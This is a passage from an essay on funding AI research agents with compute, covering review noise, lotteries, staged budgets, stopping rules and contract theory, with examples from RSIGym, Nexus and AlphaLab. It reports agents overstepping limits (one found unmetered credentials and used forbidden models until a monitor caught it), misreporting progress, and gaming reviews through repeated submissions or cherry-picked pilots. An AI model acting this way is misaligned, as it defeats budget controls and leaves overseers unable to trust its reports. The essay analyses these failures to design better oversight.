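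Disagreement among reviewers may be useful information. NIH ranks applications by their average score, so a proposal that half the panel loves and half dislikes looks the same as one that everybody finds quite good. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to choose between projects with made-up review scores. These researchers would accept an average 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale in exchange for one more unit of variance, so they would rank a project whose reviewers split evenly between 5 and 7 the same as one that every reviewer gave 6.1.

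Researchers who knew the topic well had a stronger preference for projects that divide reviewers. Using these experts' preferences instead of the plain average score would change about 10% of funding decisions when money is tight, and using the whole sample's preferences would change about 5%. But the experiment measured what scientists would choose, not whether the projects that divide reviewers turn out better. A funder of AI agents could find out by keeping each reviewer's scores and comparing them with the projects' results.

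### Drawing lots among the good proposals

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but cannot rank strong ones, a funder might as well stop ranking the strong ones. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals that fall below a standard, and the funder draws at random from the rest. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers could just identify the top 20% of applications, and that NIH would then choose among those by lot or according to its own priorities.

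A compute funder could adapt this by funding the few outstanding proposals outright, since the very best scores did carry some information, and choosing by lottery among the others that pass screening. Ignoring small differences in score would lose a little, but reviewers would spend less time arguing over them, and an unusual idea that passed screening would have the same chance as a familiar one.

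New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy have also introduced partial lotteries, some of them only to break ties. Franzoni and Veugelers, in a survey last revised in January 2026, say the effects are still being tested. In simulations, the penalty against novel research was sometimes reduced by partial lotteries and by "golden tickets", which let each panel member fund one proposal whatever the others think. These results depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, so they justify running a trial but can't replace it.

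A lottery also makes it easier to evaluate the funding. The winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so any later difference between the two groups shows the funding's effect. When reviewers choose the proposals they like best, as is usual, nobody can tell how much of the later success came from the money.

The screening also needs checking. The reliability of 0.61 across the full range of NIH applications suggests that reviewers can agree on which ones are weak, and at NeurIPS one committee accepted only about 15% of the papers that the other rejected. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as Capecchi's unanimous reviewers were. Testing the screen requires funding some of the rejected proposals. That is hard to ask of NIH at $1.7 million each, but a funder of AI agents could run a few randomly chosen 50-hour experiments from its rejects and have the results within days.

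### When an agent writes the proposal

A human applicant may spend weeks on a proposal, and that effort is weak evidence that they believe in the idea. An AI agent can write a hundred proposals in an afternoon, probably all fluent, well organised and sensibly referenced, so good writing is no longer evidence that anybody has thought hard about the experiment.

Writing skill helped applicants long before AI. Azoulay and colleagues describe an industry of consultants and seminars devoted to "grantsmanship", the craft of appealing to a panel whatever the quality of the underlying idea. The best recent evidence on AI's role comes from a team at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, which obtained the proposals, successful and unsuccessful, that two large universities sent to American federal funders between 2021 and 2025. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What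 Cost?* (2026) summarises the findings.

The team used each text to estimate how much AI had helped write it. Proposals with more AI help were closer to work that the agencies had already funded, even when comparing proposals by the same scientist. Heavy use of AI was associated with about a 4 percentage point higher chance of NIH funding and about 5% more papers, though few of these became highly cited. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the other agency in the study, the team found no such advantage, even within biomedical research.

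It is unclear how far this applies to agents, because the proposals came from people who used AI as a writing aid. The study also cannot prove that the AI caused the higher success rate. If it did, NIH's reviewers may have rewarded either the polish or the familiar ideas. Neither explanation would reassure a funder that wants its agents to explore, because many agents built on the same model could all propose slight variations on last year's successes.

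Because proposals take little effort to produce, an agent can also exploit the noise in reviews. Suppose a panel accepts a bad proposal 15% of the time. An agent that submits ten versions of the same bad proposal to panels that judge independently has about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues similarly point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. The simplest defence is to limit the number of proposals each agent may submit and to show reviewers its earlier attempts.

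### Pilot runs and AI reviewers

With human research, reading a proposal is usually far cheaper than trying out the idea. With AI agents, reading the proposal may cost more. If three experts each spend two hours on a proposal at $100 an hour, and a GPU-hour costs $3, the review costs $600 and a pilot run of 50 GPU-hours costs $150.

A pilot is useful for checking that the code runs and for measuring how much results vary by chance, but it is a poor way to decide whether an idea works, as the 50-hour test in the earlier example showed. In the arithmetic experiment, a pilot might show that models trained the same way typically differ by two points. The funder would then know, before spending 500 GPU-hours, that five models in each group could not reliably detect a one-point improvement.

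The funder should also find out how many pilots the agent ran. If each pilot of a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking promising, an agent that runs forty such pilots has an 87% chance of getting at least one promising result to put in its proposal.

AI models could also review the proposals, which would remove most of the cost of expert time. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study saw only bad papers, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model can pick out good proposals. Claude Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal is more encouraging, but there the model chose experiments and learned from each result as it went, while a reviewer has to judge a whole project in advance.

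A funder can test for itself how well an AI reviewer predicts which experiments will succeed. The reviewer records a probability of success before each experiment, and afterwards the funder checks how often the better experiment of a pair had been given the higher probability. NIH panels scored 54% on a roughly comparable test among good applications, which is only slightly better than chance. The check has to include some proposals that the AI reviewer rated poorly, or its results will have the same restricted range as the NIH data.

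Adding more copies of the same AI reviewer will help less than the reliability formula predicts. The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, but thirty copies of one model are likely to make mostly the same ones. An agent that can consult the same model could also keep revising its proposal until the model approves it.

Reviews are most useful for questions with fairly definite answers, such as whether earlier trials have already answered the research question, whether the comparison is fair and whether the test is large enough. A reviewer with access to the funder's archive would have stopped the repeater before it used any compute, but would have approved the tuner's plan, which the tuner abandoned only later.

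## Releasing compute in stages

A reviewer who approves a good plan can't know whether the agent will follow it or whether the idea will work. A funder can limit the damage by releasing compute in blocks and deciding after each block whether to release the next. Venture capitalists finance start-ups this way, and many agencies fund research a year at a time. The funder needs a rule for when to stop, and should expect some agents to try to continue past that point.

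### When to stop paying

Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being sound. The funder releases compute in blocks of 100 GPU-hours, at $300 per block. If the idea is sound, each block has a 20% chance of success, and a success is worth $6,000 and ends the project. If the idea is unsound, no block will succeed.

The first block is a good buy, because it costs $300 and has an expected return of 0.5 × 0.2 × $6,000, or $600. If it fails, the funder should become less confident, since an unsound idea always fails and a sound one fails only 80% of the time. After n failures, the chance p that the idea is sound is

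p = 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5).

The next block has an expected return of p × 0.2 × $6,000, or $1,200 × p. That is less than the $300 cost once p falls below 0.25.

| Failures so far | Chance the idea is sound | Expected return on the next $300 block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | $600 |
| 1 | 44.4% | $533 |
| 2 | 39.0% | $468 |
| 3 | 33.9% | $406 |
| 4 | 29.1% | $349 |
| 5 | 24.7% | $296 |
| 10 | 9.7% | $116 |
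| 11 | 7.9% | $95 |

The funder should therefore pay for five blocks and stop if all five fail. The $1,500 already spent makes no difference, because the funder can't get it back. Buying a sixth block just to learn more isn't worthwhile either, since another failure would only make the seventh look worse.

Under this rule, the funder abandons about a third of sound ideas, because a sound idea has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Stopping is still the right decision given what the funder knows by then.

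Paying for one block at a time also costs less on average than paying for all five at the start, because the funder stops paying after a success. This lowers the expected cost from $1,500 to $1,254 and raises the expected profit from $517 to $763. The stopping rule depends on the starting estimate, so a funder who began at 40% should stop after four failures, and one who began at 60% should stop after seven.

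Now suppose the agent decides when to stop and gives the cost only a third of its true weight, as it might if its developers trained it to succeed and penalised its use of compute only lightly. It treats a $300 block as if it cost $100, so it continues until p falls below one in twelve, which takes eleven failures.

After five blocks have failed, the agent's six extra blocks cost $1,629 on average and return $1,093, a loss of $536. They have an 18% chance of finding a success, so the agent's persistence will sometimes look wise. About a third of projects succeed within five blocks and never reach the extra ones, so the average loss over all projects is $356. This loss cuts the funder's expected profit from $763 to $407. It arises because the agent and the funder weigh the cost differently, and an agent that gave the cost no weight would never stop.

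### Better agents can need smaller budgets

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, give a general version of the stopping rule. If p₀ is the starting chance that the idea is sound, λ is the chance that a block succeeds when it is, and c is the cost of a block as a share of the value of success, then the number of blocks to pay for is

1 + log[ (c / (λ − c)) × ((1 − p₀) / p₀) ] / log(1 − λ),

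rounded down. In the example, c is 0.05 and the formula gives 5.9, so the funder pays for five blocks.

The formula can give a more capable agent fewer blocks. An agent whose blocks succeed half the time on a sound idea should get four blocks instead of five, and one whose blocks succeed 80% of the time should get only two. This is because an idea is probably bad if a very capable agent fails at it twice, while a weak agent may fail twice on a good idea. But an agent with a 10% success rate should get one block at most, because its work is barely worth the money even at the start.

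A funder may therefore do better to give its best agent less compute for any single idea than it gives weaker agents. The best agent should still get more ideas to work on.

The funder also has to know how capable the agent is. Halac and colleagues study a funder that can't observe the agent's ability, which the agent itself knows, or whether the agent is working. Either problem alone is manageable. If the funder can observe the work, it can pay for each period and stop at the right time. If it can observe ability, it can in effect sell the project to the agent at a fair price, so the agent bears the full cost of its choices.

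When the funder can observe neither, it does best by letting strong agents work for the right length of time and usually stopping weak ones too early. Longer, more generous terms for weak agents would tempt strong agents to pose as weak. The funder gives up some worthwhile research by weak agents to avoid overpaying strong ones.

These contracts use fees, bonuses and penalties, and an AI agent cannot pay a fee or a penalty. But with an AI agent, the funder can meter every GPU-hour and can test the agent on earlier projects with known answers to get some idea of its ability. Metering can show that a processor was busy, but not that the run tested the idea. The tuner, for example, used its whole allotment without running a single fair comparison.

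### Diverted blocks teach nothing

An agent that controls how money is spent also controls what the funder learns. An early version of *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) considers an entrepreneur who can invest each round of funding in a project or divert it for private benefit. If the entrepreneur diverts a round, the project produces no result, and so no evidence against it. The project still looks worth funding, and the entrepreneur can ask for more.

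Suppose the agent in the example spends four blocks on the research, diverts the fifth to something else and reports another failure. The funder now puts the chance that the idea is sound at 24.7% and stops. The true chance is still 29.1%, so another block spent on the research would have been worth buying. The diversion wasted $300 and ended a project that should have continued. If the funder had seen the diversion, it would still think the project deserved another block, which makes a threat to cut off the money hard to believe.

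The temptation to divert also means the funder should stop sooner. Suppose a diverted block is worth $100 to the agent. To make honest work more attractive, the funder has to offer the agent a share of any success, and that share has to be worth at least $100 per block on average. Each block now has to return $400 instead of $300, so p has to be at least one in three, and the funder stops after four failures instead of five. This calculation ignores the agent's hope of diverting later blocks, which would increase the share it needs.

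In the published version of their paper, Bergemann and Hege (2005) find that funding stops too early whether or not the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. Investors who can see this release money more slowly as time goes on, while those who can't release it faster. In the 2001 version, investors who watch closely have trouble committing to a final date because they can always see that another round would be worthwhile. This is a reason for even a funder with excellent records to fix the maximum number of blocks of compute before the work starts.

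### Caps for agents that cannot be paid

Most of this theory relies on paying the agent, which may mean little to an AI system once its training is over. Guo's model in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* may fit better, because its principal cannot pay the agent and can only restrict what it does. The agent values success more than the principal does, so it wants to experiment for longer. It also knows more than the principal about how promising the project was at the start.

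Asking the agent how likely an idea is to be sound does not help much. In the example, the funder would want to fund twelve blocks of compute for an idea with an 80% chance of being sound, but only two for an idea with a 30% chance. An agent that counts only a third of the compute's cost wants at least seven blocks in either case, so it has an incentive to report 80% even when the chance is 30%.

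Guo's solution is to set a limit that doesn't depend on what the agent says and let the agent stop sooner. If the limit were eight blocks, the agent with the 30% idea would stop by itself after seven failures, five more than the funder would like. The agent with the 80% idea would have to stop after eight, four fewer than the funder would like. Guo finds the same pattern under the best possible rule, with pessimistic agents experimenting too much and the most optimistic too little.

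The cap works as a sliding deadline. In Guo's model, a project can produce many successes, and each one extends the deadline, so an agent earns more time through results the funder can see. An AI funder could do the same by adding blocks of compute after each improvement, but it would first have to check that the improvement is real.

### Progress that only the agent can see

In the models above, the funder can see each success. But many projects need an intermediate breakthrough before they can produce anything the funder would recognise as a success. The agent may be the only one who knows that it has found the right design and now just has to scale it up.

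*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs, but the funder can see only the second. The agent can divert money and can lie about the first breakthrough. Lying about progress is common among people. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey of software practitioners in which 86% had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status reports.

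A single deadline works well for a project that needs only one breakthrough. If the project needs two, an agent that has not made the first will give up as the deadline approaches, because it no longer has time for both, and may divert the remaining money. The funder would like to stop the project at that point, but if it stops every agent that reports no progress, all agents will report progress whether or not they have made any.

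Green and Taylor propose that the funder guarantee funding up to a "soft" deadline and then ask the agent whether it has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says yes, it gets a fairly short, fixed time to finish. If it says no, it goes on probation, and the funder ends the project at a random time unless the agent reports progress first. The funder can draw the end date in advance and keep it secret.

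The short deadline makes lying unattractive. Suppose each block has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough, and an agent that claims progress gets four more blocks. An honest agent has a 59% chance of finishing because it needs one breakthrough, while a lying agent needs two and has an 18% chance. The lying agent may do better to admit that it has made no progress and accept probation.

Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly uses random termination, but they find something close to it in the vague penalties that agencies threaten for late reports. NIH, for example, warns that researchers whose reports are extremely late may temporarily lose funding.

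They also find that the funder can benefit from a small reporting burden, such as paperwork, and from making the first stage moderately harder than the second. Hiding the intermediate result from the agent makes the funder worse off.

The model assumes that everybody knows from the start that the project is good, which is an important limit for research. The funder ends projects only to motivate the agent, never because it has learned that the idea is bad. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) comes closer to modeling an uncertain project. In its model, a firm doesn't know how long a project should run, and its adviser wants to stay employed. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. If the firm can also learn from the project's output, the deadline starts out hard and gets softer as performance declines.

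*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) models an uncertain project in which the researcher may privately receive good news. For example, a scientist might see a promising microscope reading that no one else can interpret. In the model, such a finding proves that the project is good, so work should continue until it succeeds. A similar finding in the $300 example would raise p to 100%, and the funder should keep paying because each block would return $1,200 on average.

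If a funder adjusts the agent's bonus according to the findings it reports, the agent will hide good news. An agent that knows the project is good needs a smaller bonus to keep working, so reporting good news would reduce its bonus. Li shows that a funder facing this problem does no worse by ignoring reports and posting a schedule of bonuses in advance.

The bonus for success rises during a research stage and then drops to a low, constant level. After the drop, only agents that have privately found good news think it worth continuing, so the funder learns which agents have good news by seeing which ones keep working.

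Under Li's result, reports can still be useful for deciding whether to continue. NIH uses annual progress reports for that decision, but it generally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award. Li notes that this practice is consistent with the model.

Li's result about records may be more useful for AI agents. The funder in the model does better if it can see the findings itself, provided the research stage would then last more than two periods. Being able to verify a finding that the agent chooses to reveal doesn't help, because the agent can still withhold it. A funder that stores every result automatically may therefore gain more than one that asks the agent to attach evidence to its reports.

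### When the problem is hard

In the $300 example, failure counts as evidence against one idea, but a sound idea may also fail because the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can spend resources to think of new approaches. Each approach may be valid or flawed, and the researcher doesn't know how quickly a valid one will work.

Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds in 40% of blocks on an easy problem and 10% on a hard one. If the first approach fails in five blocks, the chance that it is valid falls to 25%. The researcher then tries a second approach, which also fails in five blocks. This makes the problem more likely to be hard, so the first five failures are weaker evidence against the first approach, and the chance that it is valid rises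 to about 28%.

In Wu's model, the best plan alternates between inventing new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. If the researcher knew how hard the problem was, it would never go back. The researcher should also put more and more effort into its existing approaches before inventing another.

Wu then adds an investor. The entrepreneur and the investor are equally eager to succeed quickly, but they disagree about how to search. The entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few new ones. The investor can encourage a broader search by offering a larger share of early successes, but may have to offer more later as both become more pessimistic about the difficulty. These two effects sometimes lead to a contract that tolerates or even rewards early failure, which can also happen in Gustavo Manso's model of innovation.

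In the earlier cases, Safdar and Saadeldin's AI agent spent weeks on variations of one design, as Wu's entrepreneur might, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped good ideas after small tests. A funder that permanently closes a project after five failures would prevent only the first mistake. It would be better to keep the code and results of abandoned ideas, and to return to those ideas if other approaches to the same problem also fail.

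### What human funders do

Funders paid out money in stages long before economists developed these models. Green and Taylor note that the ALS Association, an American charity that funds research on motor neurone disease, pays its grants quarterly and makes later years of a multi-year grant depend on satisfactory annual reports. Staged payment is also widespread in research alliances between biotechnology companies, according to work that Li cites.

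In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers studied a random sample of 794 companies backed by venture capital. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with a lot of research and few physical assets, where outsiders find it hardest to judge the work. Companies that eventually went public had received more rounds of finance and more money in total. One would expect this if investors used each round to drop weak companies, but it does not prove that staging improved results, because good companies also survive longer and need more money as they grow.

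The American government's small-business research programme has two main phases. It first pays for a feasibility study, and by default only projects that clear this phase can get money for development. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared firms that narrowly won the energy department's grants under this programme with similar firms that narrowly missed them. The first-phase grant, about $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19% and led to more patents and revenue. Howell found no such effect on venture capital from the second-phase grants, worth about $1 million.

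Howell's explanation is that the first grant lets a firm build and test a prototype, which shows investors whether the technology works. That supports spending a small amount early to resolve a large uncertainty. But the study compares firms that got a grant with firms that did not, so it can't show whether a single payment of the same total would have worked better.

ARPA-E, the American agency for high-risk energy research, manages its projects more actively than most funders. Its programme directors review progress against agreed milestones and can revise the milestones, change the budget or end the project. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, 2020) describes this process using the agency's own project records. The evidence is descriptive because there is no comparable group of ARPA-E projects that staff left alone.

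The theory and field evidence make a fair case for small first installments and for reserving the right to stop. They provide much less guidance on how often to check. A funder can use much shorter stages with an AI agent than a venture capitalist can with a human team, because the agent can hand over its results after every block, while a human team might lose a week preparing for a review.

### Milestones and decisive tests

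Milestones favour work whose progress is easy to show. Suppose a funder continues only projects that have produced an improvement after three blocks. The idea in the example has a 24% chance of doing so. A small adjustment to an existing method might have a 90% chance, even if it were worth only a few hundred dollars. An agent that wants to keep its funding would choose the adjustment, even though the bolder idea has a higher expected profit. The rule that Safdar and Saadeldin first gave their agent had a similar effect.

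A milestone can also be a test that shows whether the funder should continue, rather than an improvement. Suppose the agent can spend $300 on a test that shows for certain whether the idea is sound. Half the time it isn't, and the project ends. Otherwise, the funder pays until the project succeeds, which takes five blocks on average and leaves a profit of $4,500. The funder's expected profit is $1,950 after paying for the test, compared with $763 without it. The test would be worth buying even at almost $1,500.

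The agent meets this milestone by running the test properly, whatever the result, so it has no reason to choose a safe idea or present a failure as progress.

The test has to be decisive. An agent that can choose its own test might pick an underpowered one, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did. The funder should therefore agree on the size of the test, the comparison and what each possible result would mean before releasing the money. Some questions have no quick test. An idea may work only at a large scale, or the first attempt may fail for reasons that have little to do with the idea. The funder then has to either accept a long period without evidence or not fund the work.

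### A meter on every service

The easiest way to limit an AI agent's spending is to tell it the limit, but this relies on the agent to obey. The 48-hour gate that Kirgis and colleagues added had a similar weakness, because the agent's helper could open it. Some newer systems put the controls outside the agent.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which AI agents try to improve a smaller model. The agent works on a machine with no GPU and has to order training, evaluation and other computing from five services. Each service checks with a central system before accepting a request. The central system records what the agent is allowed to do, how much money it has left and every cost it incurs, item by item. The agent can look up its balance at any time. When the money runs out, the services reject new requests and stop any training in progress.

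This prevents an agent from overspending through the services, whether by accident or on purpose. It also saves money while the agent is thinking, because no GPU sits idle.

The meter cannot ensure that the agent spends enough. Six AI agents each had $2,500 to spend, $500 on each of five benchmarks. GPT-6 Sol spent $162, or 6.5% of its allowance, and got the lowest overall score. On two benchmarks, it submitted a system without completing any tests of it. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 83% of its allowance and came second, while Claude Opus 5 spent somewhat less and came first.

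More money did not reliably help either. Meng and colleagues doubled the allowance for two of the agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores improved, two of them only slightly. In the fourth case, Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six percentage points lower. With only one run at each budget, these differences may be mostly luck. None of the four runs used its whole allowance, so the limit did not hold them back.

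The meter also did not record spending outside the services. The agent's own reasoning ran on a separate account, and the credentials were on the machine where the agent worked. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found them soon after it started. It wrote scripts that checked its balance before and after each request, and confirmed that requests made with these credentials did not reduce the balance. It tried about 14 models, although the rules allowed it to use only one as a source of training data.

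A second AI system monitoring the runs live reported the behaviour, and the researchers stopped the run. The agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. It could have spent far more the same way, and none of it would have appeared in the ledger. A funder should keep such credentials off the agent's machine and compare the ledger with the bills from its suppliers.

### Limits and reviews in Scientist World

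In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) had AI agents turn 1,000 published papers into research tasks for other agents, for a project called Scientist World. The agents had to reproduce each paper's main result along the way. A software layer called Nexus sits between the agents and the processors. Before a job starts, Nexus checks it against the GPU-hours left for that paper, the number of processors the project may use at once, the types of machine it may use and the time limit for a single job.

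Each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but the median paper used 0.4. Together, the papers used 2,286 GPU-hours, about 3% of the total allowed. Such a cap mainly protects the funder against a few runaway projects and stops one agent from taking machines that others need.

Nexus also reviews jobs while they run. At regular intervals it saves the latest logs and wakes the agent responsible, which can continue the job, cancel it or change its approach. Many faults, such as a missing file or a rising model error, show up early, so stopping a faulty run after the first review can save hours of compute.

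These reviews are less useful for judging whether a working experiment is worthwhile, because the agent that started the job also decides whether to continue it. If the agent doesn't answer, the job carries on. A missed message therefore doesn't block a good run, but an unresponsive agent keeps using compute until it reaches a limit.

Scientist World also uses milestones. Each agent reports how far the work has got, on a scale from a method that runs to a full reproduction. The next agent inherits the files, checks the claim against the code and logs, and lowers the reported milestone if the evidence is missing. If the work falls below the standard for its stage, the system sends it back. Agents can also stop honestly by reporting that a paper is not suitable for conversion, an option that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

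Later checks sent work back at least once for 37% of the 1,000 tasks, and 573 times in total, so self-reported progress was quite often wrong or at least poorly supported. The funder Green and Taylor describe has to design deadlines around such reports because it can't verify them, whereas here another agent can check the files.

Nobody knows how many bad claims the checks missed, since no human reviewed the papers at any stage. Lu and colleagues rotated models from several developers, which should reduce the risk that every agent misses the same errors. An agent checking a reproduction can compare it with the published result, which wouldn't exist for a claim about a new idea.

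### Spending less freely near the end

Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHALAB*, describe a system from the bank Morgan Stanley that runs series of up to 50 experiments. One agent, the Strategist, proposes experiments and others carry them out. The Strategist's instructions change with the number of experiments left:

| Experiments left | Instruction to the Strategist |
|---|---|
| More than 20 | Explore freely |
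| 10 to 20 | Concentrate on promising directions |
| 5 to 10 | Make only high-confidence refinements |
| Fewer than 5 | Propose only what strong evidence supports |
| 0 | Stop and summarise |

These tiers discourage an agent from spending most of its budget on early ideas, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Kirgis and colleagues' study. An agent that follows AlphaLab's instructions would start to narrow its choices with 20 experiments left.

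The tiers are only instructions in a prompt, though, and they depend on how much budget is left rather than on what the agent has learned. An agent that has found nothing promising after 30 experiments is still told to start concentrating its experiments. The system also counts experiments, not GPU-hours, so a five-hour run uses as much of the budget as a five-minute one. This matters little when runs are about equally long, as in AlphaLab's language-model task, where each had 20 minutes on one GPU.

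AlphaLab has a separate stopping rule, which ends a series after 20 experiments without an improvement. If each experiment has a 10% chance of improving the best result, 20 failures in a row will happen about 12% of the time, so a series has a fairly good chance of improving before the rule ends it. The rule never ended a series in the published tests, because every series ran out of budget first.

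Another safeguard calls in a supervising agent when more than 40% of recent experiments fail, and a report on the whole series follows every 15 completed experiments. Even so, one small model, GPT-5.1-mini, ran 33 experiments with a faulty score calculation that made some scores infinite. It identified the fault in its own notes only after it had used up the budget. A funder could have avoided most of this waste by releasing compute for only the first few experiments until somebody had checked that the score made sense.

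RSIGym, Nexus and AlphaLab all limit total compute, but none of them calculates whether the next block is worth its cost. A funder could add this calculation by logging a few more entries. Before the first block, the agent would record the chance that the idea is sound, the chance that a block succeeds if the idea is sound, and the value of a success. The system would then update the chance that the idea is sound after every failure, and release another block only while the expected return exceeded the cost. An agent that wants more compute has a reason to exaggerate all three numbers, so the funder should use its own estimates where it can and compare the agent's earlier estimates with the results.

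## Tolerating failure to encourage exploration

Stopping a failing project saves compute, but an agent that loses its funding whenever a project fails has a reason to choose projects that seldom fail. A funder who wants exploration may therefore have to tolerate some failures. Economists have worked out when this should be worthwhile, and some have tried to measure whether it is.

### A known method and a new one

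*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an agent that works for two rounds, each ending in success or failure. In each round, the agent can use a known method or a new one. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and a 60% chance of being poor, in which case it succeeds 15% of the time. Nobody knows in advance whether the new method is good or poor.

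In the first round, the new method is the worse bet. Its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 45%. But the result also gives the agent information. After a success, the chance that the new method is good rises to 80%, so the agent should keep using it and can expect to succeed 75% of the time. After a failure, the chance drops to about 7%, and the agent should go back to the known method. The expected number of successes over both rounds is

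known method throughout: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

new method first: 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.0625.

Economists call the first plan exploitation and the second exploration. The gain from exploring is small here because the agent has only one round left to use what it learns. Over ten rounds, an agent that tries the new method once and then sticks with whichever method looks better can expect about 5.96 successes, compared with 5 from the known method.

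Manso notes that exploration is also more valuable to a team, because everyone can use the discovery. Suppose ten copies of an AI agent work for two rounds, and only one copy tries the new method in the first round. If it succeeds, all ten use the new method in the second. The team can then expect 11.075 successes over the two rounds, compared with 10 if no copy tries the new method. This gain is about seventeen times what a single copy working alone could expect from the same trial.

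The agent in this example drops the new method after a single failure. Tolerating failure can therefore mean retaining the agent after its idea fails, without persisting with the idea.

Now suppose the funder renews the agent's compute only if the first round succeeds. An agent that wants a renewal chooses the known method, because it has a 50% chance of success and the new one has a 45% chance. The funder can then expect only 0.75 successes, because half the time there is no second round.

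This result depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The chance of passing two such reviews in a row is 25% with the known method and about 34% with the new one, because a new method that succeeds once will probably succeed again. Strict renewal does the most harm when the agent optimizes mainly for the next review. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which made long runs of small changes, in effect faced a review after every experiment.

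### What the funder should pay for

Manso also works out the cheapest way to pay an agent to explore when the funder can see successes and failures but can't see which method the agent used. The agent might also shirk, so the payments have to make it work as well as explore. To put numbers on this, suppose either method costs the agent $100 of effort per round, and an agent that makes no effort still succeeds a quarter of the time by luck. Manso's formulas then give these total payments:

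| Results of the two rounds | To get the known method | To get the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | $1,300 | $659 |
| Success, then failure | $900 | $0 |
| Failure, then success | $400 | $400 |
| Failure, then failure | $0 | $0 |

A funder who wants an agent to use the known method pays for every success, and pays most for an early one. A funder who wants it to use the new method pays nothing for a first-round success alone, because the known method is more likely to produce one. This funder pays only after the second round, and pays most for two successes in a row, which are more likely with the new method. Under this scheme, the agent gets $400 if it fails and then succeeds, but nothing if it succeeds and then fails.

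The early bonus in the first contract is large because it has to keep the agent from experimenting. If the funder paid the same amount for every success, the agent would try the new method anyway, since it produces more successes over the two rounds. So a bonus for early results discourages exploration, though rewarding results doesn't always do so.

In this example, the agent earns nothing for failure alone. A first-round failure is only 1.1 times as likely with the new method as with the known one, so it is weak evidence that the agent explored. Two successes are 1.35 times as likely with the new method, so they are better evidence.

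An early failure can also be stronger evidence than two successes that the agent tried the new method. Suppose the known method succeeds 80% of the time, while the new one has a 70% chance of always working and otherwise never works. An early failure is 1.5 times as likely with the new method, while two successes are only 1.09 times as likely. If the new method also requires enough extra effort from the agent, the funder does best by paying for early failure. But an agent can also fail by doing nothing, so the funder has to raise the reward for two successes as well.

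Arrangements that protect people after a failure are fairly common. Manso's examples in *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) include academic tenure, bankruptcy laws that favour debtors, and "golden parachutes", the large payments some executives get when they lose their jobs.

To encourage exploration, the funder also has to commit to a contract that covers both rounds. Manso shows that a series of one-round contracts costs more and sometimes can't encourage exploration at all. The agent has to find out how the first round went, or it won't know whether to switch.

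The need for commitment conflicts with releasing compute in stages, where the funder's main protection is its freedom to stop. In Manso's model, the threat of stopping discourages shirking but encourages the agent to use the known method. The funder should stop more readily than the expected returns alone would justify if the agent is mainly tempted to shirk, and less readily if it is mainly tempted to use the known method.

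A funder can get some of both benefits by setting separate limits for ideas and agents. In the earlier $300 example, the funder would still end each idea after five failed blocks, but would promise the agent enough compute to try several ideas. An AI agent's rewards would have to be training scores or further compute, and agents may not respond to those as people respond to money.

### A lemonade stand with a better location

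*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory on people who ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Players chose the location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried selling anywhere else.

The best location was the school district, but selling there required almost the opposite strategy. Customers wanted lemonade that was sweeter, cheaper, and pink instead of green. A player who moved the stand but kept the old recipe would do worse at first, which makes exploration unattractive to someone whose pay depends on every round.

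The groups differed only in how they were paid and whether the game could end early:

| Terms | Players who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| Last ten rounds, but the game ends early if first-half profits are low | 45% |
| As above, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

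Players who shared in all the profits mostly adjusted the previous manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored a lot but less carefully. Only 55% of them recorded their choices and profits in the table provided, compared with 82% of those paid for the last ten rounds. So freedom to fail led people to explore, and the later reward seems to have made them do it systematically. The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit.

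The economists designed the game so that a better location existed than the one the previous manager used. If the manager's strategy had already been the best, the most successful contract in the experiment would have encouraged people to spend ten rounds looking for a better one that didn't exist. The experiment shows how to get people to explore, but a funder still has to decide whether exploring is worthwhile.

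### Funding people for longer

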